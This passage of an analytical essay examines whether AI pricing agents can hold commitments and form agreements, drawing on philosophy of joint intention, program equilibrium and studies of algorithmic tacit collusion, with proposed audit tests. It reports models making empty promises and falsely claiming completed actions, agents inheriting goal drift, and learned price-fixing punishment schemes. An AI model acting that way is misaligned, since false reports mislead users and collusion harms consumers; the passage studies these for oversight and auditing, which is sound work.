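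Keshet's argument depends more on intrinsic intentionality than on randomness. A state has intrinsic intentionality, in Keshet's sense, if it is meaningful to the system itself and not just to people who interpret it. Keshet would still object if an operator removed the randomness by always choosing the most probable word. Randomness is also compatible with a stable plan, since two runs can word their reasons differently and both hold the price at $10. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not establish intrinsic intentionality. But functionalists also care about the internal causes of behaviour, so the reply does not answer their whole position.

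The main question is whether stable dispositions with the right internal causes could be enough for commitment. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that they could be, and call for tests of how stable a model's behaviour is under different prompts. An experimenter could let a pricing agent plan to hold its price until Friday, then run 100 copies from that point with reworded instructions and irrelevant news. If nearly all the copies held the price, and the few that changed it had learned something that made the plan impossible or pointless, that would be evidence of commitment.

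Behaviour cannot show that a plan means anything to the agent, so no test result would force Keshet to change position. But the claim that models cannot reconcile conflicting statements can be tested. An experimenter could show an agent a promise it had broken and see whether it noticed the conflict and changed what it did next.

An overseer can use such results without deciding who is right. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which on this view stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the models. A regulator could agree and still want to know whether an agent will stick to its plan.

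### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Some agents promise later action that nothing in their tools or software can carry out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a promise an empty commitment. For example, a chatbot may promise to remind a user tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes.

Models received 293 requests, such as one to remind the user to pay rent the next morning. In one set-up, the model had no tools. In another, it had basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator. Three more set-ups each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasted between sessions, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

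Without tools or any information about when they would run, four small open-weight models gave a bad answer 45.9% of the time. In 37.2% of all answers they made an empty promise, and in 8.7% they claimed to have already done something they had not. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of answers, usually telling the user that it could not help or how to get the reminder another way. (It also served as the judge, so it was marking its own answers.)

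Having a scheduler reduced the small models' failure rate to 14.8%, but they scheduled no task for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. The 7.6% figure excludes replies that mainly asked the user for details.

Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies. When the small models had no tools, telling them when they would run cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler. Instructing them to use the right tool or decline worked better, but it also made them decline more reminders they could have set. Having a checker flag bad answers for the models to rewrite removed the most failures, though it did not make them use the scheduler.

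The exact rates are uncertain. The judge flagged some answers that human annotators considered honest, so the headline figure could be as low as 31.5%. The researchers wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these produced more failures than requests adapted from real voice commands (51.7% against 26.2%).

Unlike most questions about intention, whether an agent's promise is empty depends on the operator's settings, which an auditor can check. If shop A's agent tells shop B's agent that it will hold its price all month, A's settings show whether A's agent could do so. An empty promise can still matter in competition law, because B's agent may rely on it. The promise could even express a sincere intention by Cohen and Levesque's definition, which depends on what the agent believes it can do.

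### Acting on a plan after a delay

An agent that can carry out a plan may still fail to do so at the right time. Psychologists call the ability to remember to act later "prospective memory". *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as making toast, and must notice whether any of 81 postponed tasks is due. The tasks include taking medication at 21:00 and booking an appointment when a slot opens.

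The score penalised missed tasks and mistimed actions. In the best of eight set-ups, agents could choose to receive regular prompts to check for changes. The average score across eight models was 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. Tasks that the agent heard about on one day and had to do on another were harder, as were tasks that somebody had rescheduled or changed. Agents got no more than half of either kind right in any set-up. None of the models belonged to the GPT-6 generation, so current agents may do better.

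Keeping a to-do list raised the average score only slightly, from 60.0% to 62.8%, and cut wrongly timed actions from 199 to 134. But success on tasks carried over from an earlier day fell from 44.6% to 37.5%. The week contained only seven such tasks, and the drop amounts to four fewer successes in 56 attempts, so it may be due to chance.

*TriggerBench* (2026) distinguishes remembering a plan from acting on it. Models could retrieve a stored item from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text almost perfectly when asked, but were much worse at acting on one unprompted. If an agent can recite a plan but the plan does not change what it does, the plan is not a functional intention. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this problem with a system that separates storing an intention from deciding when to act on it.

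To find out whether an agent followed its plan, an auditor needs a record that the agent did not write. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's stated plan and final report with an automatic log of its actions. For a pricing agent, the log would show whether it held its price until Friday as planned. An agent can depart from its plan and still have been committed to it, because Cohen and Levesque's conditions allow it to drop a goal that has become impossible or irrelevant. The auditor should therefore also check what the agent learned after making the plan.

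### Where the commitment sits

If shop A's agent holds its price until Friday, something must have carried the plan over from Monday. It could be the model's weights (the internal settings that training produced), the owner's instructions, a memory file, or a separate program such as a scheduler. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting each kind of persistence separately, since an agent may keep its memories, unfinished tasks or permission to act without the others.

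Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested an agent in which ordinary code stored the plan outside the language model, and the model consulted it while playing a puzzle game. The agent never abandoned the plan when the store was on, but the abandonment rate rose to 100% when it was off. The evidence is thin, because the comparison covers one game, the rate could be calculated in only two of the three runs without the store, and no agent completed a level.

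"Abandonment" is also a misleading word for the result, because the model never saw the plan it departed from. With the store off, the software still worked out the plan that the full system would have adopted, but did not show it to the model. The experiment shows that the model did not arrive at the same plan by itself, so the commitment depended on the store.

The text an agent receives can also weaken its commitment. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too. An auditor who tests a pricing agent with an empty history could therefore overestimate how firmly the agent will keep to its goal in a shop where it inherits months of notes.

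The auditor can locate a commitment by changing one part of the system at a time. Suppose the memory file of shop A's agent contains the line "hold the price until the end of December". The auditor could delete the line, give the same file to a different model, or reword the owner's instructions, and run the agent many times after each change. If the agent stops holding the price only when the line is deleted, the commitment depends on the file. If it still holds the price after the deletion and the rewording but not after the change of model, the cause is probably in the weights.

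A scheduler complicates this test. Suppose the agent has scheduled a price cut for any day B undercuts the shop. The cut will happen even if the agent has since lost its notes and would no longer choose to punish B. The model is no longer committed to the threat, but the shop's system will still carry it out, so an auditor who examines only the model will miss it.

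## What turns two intentions into an agreement

Shop A's agent and shop B's agent may each be committed to a high price without having agreed on anything. Similarly, two strangers can walk down the same road at the same pace, each meaning to reach the station, without walking there together. Philosophers disagree about what more walking together would require, and their answers set different standards for when software agents have an agreement.

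### Lewis: each conforms because the other does

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how people can coordinate without having agreed to. Language is the hardest case, since the first speakers could hardly have used discussion to settle what words mean. For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if, roughly, nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as they do. A different regularity must also have been possible, just as a country that drives on the right could have driven on the left. All this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone has reason to believe it, to believe that the others believe it, and so on.

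In a single round, pricing high cannot be a convention between the two shops, because each does better by undercutting a rival that prices high. Over repeated rounds, following a reward-punishment scheme can be a convention, because a patient shop that expects its rival to follow the harsh scheme does better by following it too. The scheme they use is partly arbitrary, since they could have built it around a different high price.

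To take part in a convention, a program needs some expectation about its rival, and its own price has to depend on that expectation. Two frozen Q-learners can follow the harsh scheme exactly and still not meet this condition, because neither table contains a prediction of what the other shop will charge. A language-model agent might meet it. Agent A's notes may contain a prediction that B will match a high price, and an auditor can change that prediction and see whether A's price changes. Common knowledge is a stronger requirement, but Lewis does not require an endless series of thoughts. A price history may be a sufficient basis if both agents can see it and can see that the other sees it.

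A convention of this kind between two sellers is tacit collusion. Neither seller has sought or given assent, so there is no agreement under American law.

### Bratman: plans that mesh

Bratman extended his planning theory from one person to two. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to happen through the other's intention and through plans that mesh, and all of this is common knowledge between them. If one insists on red all over and the other on blue, their plans do not mesh. Bratman describes a gangster who intends that he and another man go to New York together, and plans to do this by putting the man in the boot of his car. The gangster's plan bypasses the other man's intention, so the two do not share an intention.

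By this standard, A's agent would have to intend that *both* shops keep their prices high, partly because B's agent intends the same. A reward-punishment scheme does not guarantee this. A's program may only need B's price to be high, whatever the reason, so it would work equally well if a supplier forced B to charge more. The agents' plans must also mesh. If A's agent holds its list price while emailing discount codes to B's customers, its plan conflicts with B's, even though the published prices match.

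An auditor could look for help as well as punishment, since someone who intends both parties to succeed has a reason to help the other do their part. Suppose B's agent lists a novel at $1 instead of $10, obviously by mistake. An agent that shares an intention with B's agent might point out the error or wait for a correction, while one that only follows the harsh scheme would cut its own price at once.

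### Gilbert: neither can leave alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that matching goals and common knowledge are not enough for two people to be doing something together. *Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) describes Jack and Sue walking side by side. Each wants to go on doing so, and each knows that the other does. Then Jack draws ahead. If they are out for a walk together, Sue is entitled to call out, a little impatiently, that he should slow down. If they merely have the same goal, Jack may be imprudent or inconsiderate, but he owes her nothing, so she has no such entitlement. Gilbert argues that Sue would gain it if Jack asked to join her and she said yes, but not if each had only announced the goal aloud.

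Gilbert calls the result a joint commitment. Each party openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and once this is common knowledge, both become bound at the same moment. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) contrasts this with a personal decision. Sophia, who has decided to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, can change her mind on her own. A party to a joint commitment normally cannot end it without the other party, who has the standing to demand that the first keep to it and to rebuke them if they don't. Standing differs from power, since a robber with a gun can get a victim's money but has no standing to demand it.

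A price war is closer to the robber's threat than to Sue's complaint, because it makes undercutting expensive whether or not B owed A a high price. Two sellers could understand each other's reward-punishment schemes perfectly and still have no joint commitment.

Language models learn from text that contains many reproaches, so a reproachful message from A's agent would be weak evidence that it regards B as bound. A better test is whether A's agent regards itself as bound. In every run, B's agent would promise to hold its price for a month and not to retaliate. In half the runs, B's agent would add that A is free to do as it likes, and in the other half, that B is counting on A to keep to their arrangement. If A's agent undercuts more often when told that A is free, then B's consent matters to it apart from any threat of retaliation.

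Bratman accepts that people who share an intention usually owe each other something, but he attributes this to ordinary moral principles, such as those about encouraging others to rely on you. Competition law does not depend on who is right. Much as in Gilbert's account, an agreement in competition law begins when one side seeks assent and the other gives it. But the parties do not have to be bound, as the quinine makers' gentlemen's agreement showed. If two pricing agents demanded performance from each other, that would help to prove an agreement, but the absence of such demands would not disprove one.

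### Agreement by inspection

A person has to trust what another person says about their intentions. Programs can sometimes read each other instead. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file, which another program can open and compare with its own. Suppose each shop owner submits a program to a computer that shows each program the other's code. The programs then choose their prices, once. A's owner submits this:

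*Price high if your code is identical to mine. Otherwise, price low.*

If B's owner submits the same program, the programs match and each shop earns 10. If A's owner submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and prices low, so A earns 6 at most. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium". The shops never meet again, so this result doesn't depend on the threat of future punishment. Tennenholtz remarks that this gives an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate".

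More generally, Tennenholtz proves that suitable programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure no matter what the others did. For the two shops, that is at least 6 each. In one such outcome, B always prices high and A prices high three quarters of the time, which earns A 11 and B 8 on average. Reading code therefore makes high prices possible, but someone still has to choose how the shops will divide the gain.

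The identical-code program is also fragile. If B's owner adds a space or renames a variable, both programs price low, even though they still work the same way. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. They compare a world of such programs to all-out war between incompatible cliques. An owner could supply a list of acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

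This weakness would help a competition authority, because two owners who had never been in touch would be very unlikely to write the same program character for character. Identical code would suggest that they had communicated or had a common supplier.

A's program could instead run B's program to see what it does. But if B's program also begins by running A's, neither ever finishes. One way to prevent this is for each program to set a high price on a small random fraction of occasions without running the other, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs of this kind in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. These programs are less fragile because they treat two programs that act alike as the same.

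### Proving that the other will price high

Barasz and colleagues repair the program with logic. In the shop example, their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will price high against it. It prices high if it finds one and low otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can exploit FairBot, because it never prices high against a program that prices low.

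When both shops use FairBot, both price high, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S.

Let S be the statement "both programs price high". The argument then runs as follows:

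1. The code shows that A prices high if there is a proof that B will, and that B prices high if there is a proof that A will.
2. Suppose that S is provable. Then there is a proof that B prices high and a proof that A does, because S asserts both.
3. By step 1, both programs would then price high, which makes S true.
4. So the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
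6. Each program searches for a proof that the other will price high, finds one, and prices high.

At step 2 the argument only supposes that a proof exists. Löb's theorem turns this supposition into an actual proof, using a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof of L, so it can prove both L and that L is provable, which together give a proof of S. By step 4, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L states. This proves L, and S follows.

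Two FairBots will both price high against each other even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. But FairBot also prices high against a program that always prices high, and so earns 10 when it could have earned 14 by undercutting. Barasz and colleagues therefore add a second condition in PrudentBot, which prices high only if it can also prove that its rival would price low against a program that always prices low. PrudentBot still prices high against FairBot and against itself, but it undercuts a program that always prices high.

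FairBot's high price depends by design on the other program's high price, which makes this a very pure case of mutual dependence. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge how artificial the set-up is, since it needs a perfectly reliable exchange of code and the searches might take impossibly long. They mention a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops the theorem for agents with limited resources. Neither would help much with a language-model agent, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights and the text it has just read. Such agents could still read each other's instructions and make a good guess at what the other will do.

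### Salcedo: algorithms that rivals can decode

Shops don't normally show each other their code, but a rival may still work out what a pricing program does. Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016) models firms that commit to an algorithm in the short run but may, over time, discover each other's algorithms and revise their own. Salcedo concludes that such algorithms "inevitably" lead to collusion. Within certain parameter ranges, the firms' long-run joint profits are close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

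The two shops show how this could happen. Suppose A's program always prices low. B could also always price low, but it would earn just as much for now with a program that copies A's last price, since both shops would still price low. When A next revises its program, its best choice is to install a copying program too and start with a high price, because B will match it. Both then earn 10 a round instead of 6. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) uses this reasoning to explain why prices do not stay low permanently in a similar model.

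*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) describes the practical relevance of Salcedo's result as controversial, because the result depends crucially on each algorithm being able to observe and "decode" the others, which stay unchanged in the meantime.

Decoding may be the easier part to defend. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, an algorithm is a rule that sets a price in response to the rival's price. With ten possible prices, B can learn A's whole rule by trying each price once, without seeing any code. This would work on a simple copying program but badly on a language-model agent, whose response to the same price can change with its notes or instructions.

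The assumption that algorithms stay unchanged is harder to accept, because Salcedo's result needs firms that almost never revise them. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, measure how much weight a firm gives to what happens after its rival's next revision. The result holds as this weight approaches zero. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a weight of 0.1 means one revision every 180 years. If firms revise five times a year, the weight is about 0.99, and a wide range of outcomes is possible.

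Lamba and Zhuk still get a weaker result when sellers revise their algorithms frequently. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns roughly a monopoly profit or more. But this assumes that each seller responds only to its rival's current algorithm and ignores everything that came before. They defend the assumption by arguing that the other equilibria need implausibly complicated sequences of algorithms. That defence is reasonable, but it makes collusion likely in their model rather than inevitable.

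### Copies of one model

Two shops might also use the same language model. Each copy could then reason that the other will make the same choice because it is the same model. The argument is older than language models. Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard's version, in which two rational players expect to reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Each player therefore compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice, and cooperates. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

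Suppose A's agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability *p*. If it counts its own choice as evidence of the copy's, it values a high price at 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and a low price at 6*p* + 14(1 − *p*), so the high price is better when *p* is above 0.75. A critic will answer that A's choice has no effect on B's, so pricing low earns A 4 more whatever the copy does. Decision theorists still disagree about who is right, but an overseer only needs to know which way a particular model reasons. If it reasons like the critic, both copies will price low, and their prices will match just as they would if both priced high.

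Matching prices can therefore have three explanations, which call for different tests:

- **Correlation.** Both agents price high because they have the same weights and similar instructions, and neither takes the other into account. If an auditor tells A's agent that its rival is now a different model or a person, its price should stay the same.
- **Mutual expectation.** Each agent prices high because it expects the other to. A's price should fall if the auditor gives it good reason to expect a low price from B.
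- **Agreement.** The expectations rest on assent that one agent sought and the other gave. A's price may change if the auditor removes the exchange from its record.

Howard's two students are a case of correlation. Neither has to think about the other to get the sum right.

### What language models do without communicating

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on how much of the matching between models is correlation. They gave more than 20 models the questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions with a short list of options, such as five years or five prizes. Under the "pick" instruction, the player chose an option. Under "coordinate", it was paired with an unseen partner, and both scored only if they chose the same option.

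The researchers multiplied the chance that two randomly selected answers match by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1 on this index, and perfect matching on a five-option question scores 5. The average scores were:

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
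| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People rarely matched without a reason to, but the models matched nearly as often without one as with one. In Nottingham, the instruction to coordinate raised the people's score by 0.98, the Llama models' by 0.29 and the Qwen models' by 0.15. Most of the models' success therefore looks like correlation, and thinking about a partner seems to add only a little.

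Individual questions show the same pattern. When people trying to coordinate chose among winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, they overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71 when asked to coordinate, slightly below the 2.8 they scored when asked only to pick an option. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people guessing what a partner would choose mostly chose 2000.

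Some models did consider their partner, often writing that they were choosing the first option because another language model probably would. This is an expectation about the other player, but a poor one to rely on because the researchers shuffled the lists. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, did no better when made to reason for longer, and often produced an elaborate argument for picking whatever came first.

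Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixture of families, as one would expect if coordination depends mostly on shared training. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the people's Nottingham score by 0.87 under the instruction to coordinate. But telling the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham raised a mixed group's score to the human level or above. A sentence in the instructions can therefore give models much of the help in coordinating that people get from a shared background.

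These results apply only partly to pricing, because either shop gains by undercutting the other, while nobody gains by departing from the common choice in the matching questions. The results bear more directly on *which* high price two agents would choose if both already wanted one. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, thought that an option that stands out can start a convention without discussion, and the same price may stand out to two copies of a model. The main results also come from open-weight models of 2024 and 2025, so current agents may be better at anticipating a partner.

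### Could reading code count as contact?

Courts applying competition law look for contact between the firms, and most of these cases involve none. Two sellers whose expectations come from published prices have not communicated, and neither have two copies of a model that happen to reason alike. *Gibson v. Cendyn* suggests that using the same model would not change this.

Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, would treat algorithmic tacit collusion as a "tacit agreement". Sethi argues in part that courts could order firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices, which would answer Breyer's worry about remedies. But a workable remedy does not show that anyone assented to anything, so this argument better supports a new rule against certain algorithms than calling their use an agreement.

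Learning a rival's rule by trying out prices is a less clear case. Lamba and Zhuk think it falls outside standard antitrust law because it involves no direct communication. In their model, though, the trials lose a shop little money, because each price lasts only a moment and hardly anyone buys at it. A price that appears for a second in the middle of the night does little except provoke a reaction from the other shop. Such a price resembles the airlines' future fares, which the US Justice Department treated as a form of negotiation.

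Whether reading a rival's code counts as contact should depend on how the reader obtained it. Suppose both owners deliberately let their programs read each other's code. The code reveals more than an announcement of next month's price would, because it shows how the shop will respond to *any* price its rival sets. The limits that *Suiker Unie* sets on revealing one's intentions to a competitor should presumably cover disclosure in code too. In the United States, submitting a program like FairBot could be an offer, and answering with another could be an acceptance. Gilbert's 1990 description of commitment fits the exchange closely, since neither party is committed until the other is.

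Publishing the code to everyone is harder to classify. Shops already advertise that they will match any competitor's lower price, which is a simple pricing rule that rivals can read. If both shops make this promise, a shop that undercuts no longer earns 14, because the other shop's customers get the low price too, and each shop earns 6. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites earlier work showing that these clauses can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice. But a price-match promise is much more useful to customers than a file that sets out how a shop will punish its rival, so publishing such a file looks more like a message to the rival.

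If B's agent finds A's instructions in a leaked file, A has neither sought assent nor chosen to disclose anything. B has learned something useful, but the two have not coordinated. That could change if A's owner discovers the leak and leaves the file in place, knowing that B's agent reads it every morning. An authority would then want to see the access logs and rerun B's agent without the file.

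## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The Q-learners in the two shops cannot read each other's code or send messages. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues published an experiment on whether such programs would still learn to keep prices high and, if so, what kept them high. Most later work on reinforcement learners and prices extends or disputes this experiment.

### The experiment

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. In each round, both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time. If each chose its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. Their combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.92.

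Each program remembers only the last round's two prices, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 prices to choose from in each, its table has 3,375 entries, compared with eight in the two-shop example. The programs choose prices at random at first and then experiment less and less. The discount factor is 0.95.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

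A gain of 0 means the firms earn what they would under competition, and a gain of 1 means they earn what a monopolist selling both products would. In the main set-up, the gain averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions. A firm in this market earns about 0.22 per round under competition and 0.34 under full collusion, so the programs earned about 0.32 each, or 44% more than under competition. The gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

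### The forced price cut

To test whether the programs punished undercutting, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round. The other program kept following its learned policy throughout, and the first returned to its own learned policy in the next round.

The second program responded by cutting its own price. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the second one dropped to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In most cases, both prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

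This response is better evidence of mutual dependence than the high price is. It shows that each program's price depends on the other's, and that each firm would lose by undercutting because of how the other would react.

After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further in the next round, including the first program, which had been forced to make the cut. If prices were only drifting back to their usual level, they should have started rising at once. The further cuts look like a price war that the first program's policy already allowed for.

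Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where punishment could not work. Programs with no memory cannot punish a price cut, and their profit gains were small. Punishment also deters little when programs give future profits little weight, and the gain fell to 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Much of that remaining gain may arise because the list of available prices did not include the exact competitive price. The gain rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which theory does not predict. The researchers suspect that the programs learn less well there.

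*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) had the programs take turns setting prices instead, since real sellers rarely change prices at the same instant. With only a few prices to choose from, the programs often learned reward-punishment schemes. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which prices drifted down and then jumped back up. The cycles kept the average price above the competitive level, but they were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one firm could have earned more by pricing differently.

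### High prices from failed learning

A seller may also fail to undercut because it has never learned that undercutting is profitable. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies programs called bandits, which track only how much each of their own prices has earned. They cannot observe a rival's prices and do not account for a rival's existence.

Suppose both shops use the same bandit, which makes no random choices. Both try the high price first and earn 10 each, then both try the low price and earn 6 each. Because they have the same data and the same rule, they keep making the same choices. Neither ever prices low while the other prices high, which would earn it 14, so both bandits rate the high price as better.

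Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical bandits of this kind always end up pricing high. If both keep experimenting at random forever, they never price high in the long run, because each sometimes undercuts the other and learns that this is more profitable. If the randomness fades, the outcome depends on which experiments happened to coincide. These bandits are a clear case of correlation, since neither takes the other into account. A ban on using competitors' prices would therefore not necessarily prevent high prices.

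Programs that do see their rival's prices can fail in a similar way. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses Q-learners that experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. Suppose every number in shop A's table starts at 0 and both shops happen to price high in every experimental round. After one update, the entry for repeating the high price rises to 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, while the entry for undercutting is still 0. When the experiments stop, the program chooses the high price and keeps choosing it.

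The proof covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and it gives a minimum probability for this outcome. That minimum can be tiny. If two shops each picked between two prices with equal probability, both would price high ten times in a row about once in a million attempts. Other sequences of experiments can lead to the same result, so the true probability is higher, but the proof does not establish by how much. The proof also applies to the competitive price, which two shops can settle on just as easily if they happen to try only that one.

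Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which a learned table contains the harsh scheme instead. The same learning rule can therefore produce either a seller that punishes undercutting or one that never learned what undercutting earns.

### The reply on exploration

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes raised an earlier version of this challenge when they found high prices among learners with no memory or no concern for the future. Such learners could not be sustaining a reward-punishment scheme. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call this "spurious" collusion and trace it to how the programs explored.

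Asker and colleagues set all the initial profit estimates far too high. Whatever price such a program tries, it earns less than estimated, so it lowers the estimate for that price and tries another. It stops exploring once its estimates match what it has been earning, and it may never have tested undercutting a rival whose prices have settled. The programs in the 2020 experiment started with neutral estimates and experimented at random.

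The 2023 paper compares random exploration with inflated starting estimates in a market where the unit cost is 1 and customers will pay up to 2. Programs without memory that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that started with inflated estimates settled much higher. Among programs with memory that explored at random, only patient ones charged high prices, and these punished a forced price cut. Programs with inflated estimates did not punish a forced cut when they lacked memory or patience.

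This is a good defence of the 2020 result and shows that the forced cut can expose failed learning, but it is less reassuring about real shops. Random experiments cost money, so a firm has a reason to limit them, and limited exploration makes spurious collusion likely.

### Is the price war a punishment?

Other critics question what the forced cut shows. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) forced a program to *raise* its price, and a price war also followed. Some pairs of programs settled on an outcome worse than competition and penalised departures from it.

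If shop A raises its price, shop B gains customers and has no reason to punish A. If a price war follows anyway, this suggests that B's program reacts to any unfamiliar pair of prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly suggests that the programs have only learned to return to their usual price after a shock.

The 2023 reply points out that some standard collusive strategies, including the harsh scheme, also punish price rises, but it admits that learning to do so by trial and error is puzzling. A program that starts a price war after any price change still makes undercutting unprofitable, so the firms' high prices depend on each other. But the fact that it also reacts this way to price rises weakens the case that it starts price wars *in order to* deter undercutting. An auditor should therefore test how the program responds to forced price rises as well as cuts.

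The auditor also needs to check which program reacts to a price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes learning programs whose only input is their own past prices and which learn to punish themselves for departing from a high price. Undercutting is unprofitable for such a program even though its rival never responds. An auditor who measured only the profit from a forced price cut would wrongly conclude that the two programs depend on each other.

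den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, wanted to know how often the learned strategies are collusive equilibria. With 15 prices there are far too many possible strategies to check, so they cut the list to two prices, which leaves 16 strategies for each firm. Three of these form an equilibrium when both firms use them: always pricing low, the harsh scheme, and "win-stay, lose-shift". A firm using win-stay, lose-shift prices high if both firms chose the same price last time, and low if they chose different ones. After one firm undercuts, both price low for one round and then return to the high price.

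A single low round is too short to deter undercutting in the two-shop example, but it is enough in den Boer and colleagues' market, where a firm gains only about 0.03 by undercutting and loses about 0.11 in a low round. Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41% settled on win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% on the harsh scheme. Another 3.6% always priced low, and about 53% reached no equilibrium.

So collusive equilibria were common but were not a majority of the outcomes. The results were somewhat more favourable in the 15-price experiment, where about half of the sessions ended with each program making its best reply to the other, and the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2%.

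*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also proves that two Q-learners sharing a single table can arrive at a collusive strategy. Chica and colleagues explain that the players learn win-stay, lose-shift if the starting estimates are high enough. Inflated estimates can therefore lead to a real punishment scheme in one setting and to failed learning in another, so an auditor cannot classify a program from its starting values alone.

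### Slow learning and identical settings

The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds to settle with a moderate amount of experimentation. A shop that changes its price every five minutes would take about eight years to complete that many rounds.

Part of the delay is unavoidable for this kind of learner, because punishing a rival achieves little while the rival is still choosing many of its prices at random. In the two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy could not be an equilibrium until the rate of experimentation had fallen below about 29%, which took more than 12,000 rounds. When the researchers made experimentation fade ten times faster, the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium fell from 46% to 16%.

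The version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* also criticises the experiments for giving both firms the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and for starting them at the same moment. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. The criticism is fair, but firms can end up with matching software without agreeing on anything, for example by buying it from the same supplier.

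The objection about speed has weakened. Prices in the 2020 experiment began to rise long before learning was complete, and firms can do much of the training in a simulator. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that learners based on neural networks reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learners, though only in some runs. In those runs, the programs made undercutting unprofitable by punishing it. This partly updates *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025), which found credible punishment only among Q-learners with tables. In most of the neural-network studies it reviewed, researchers had either not forced a price cut or had seen only a weak reaction to one.

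### New partners

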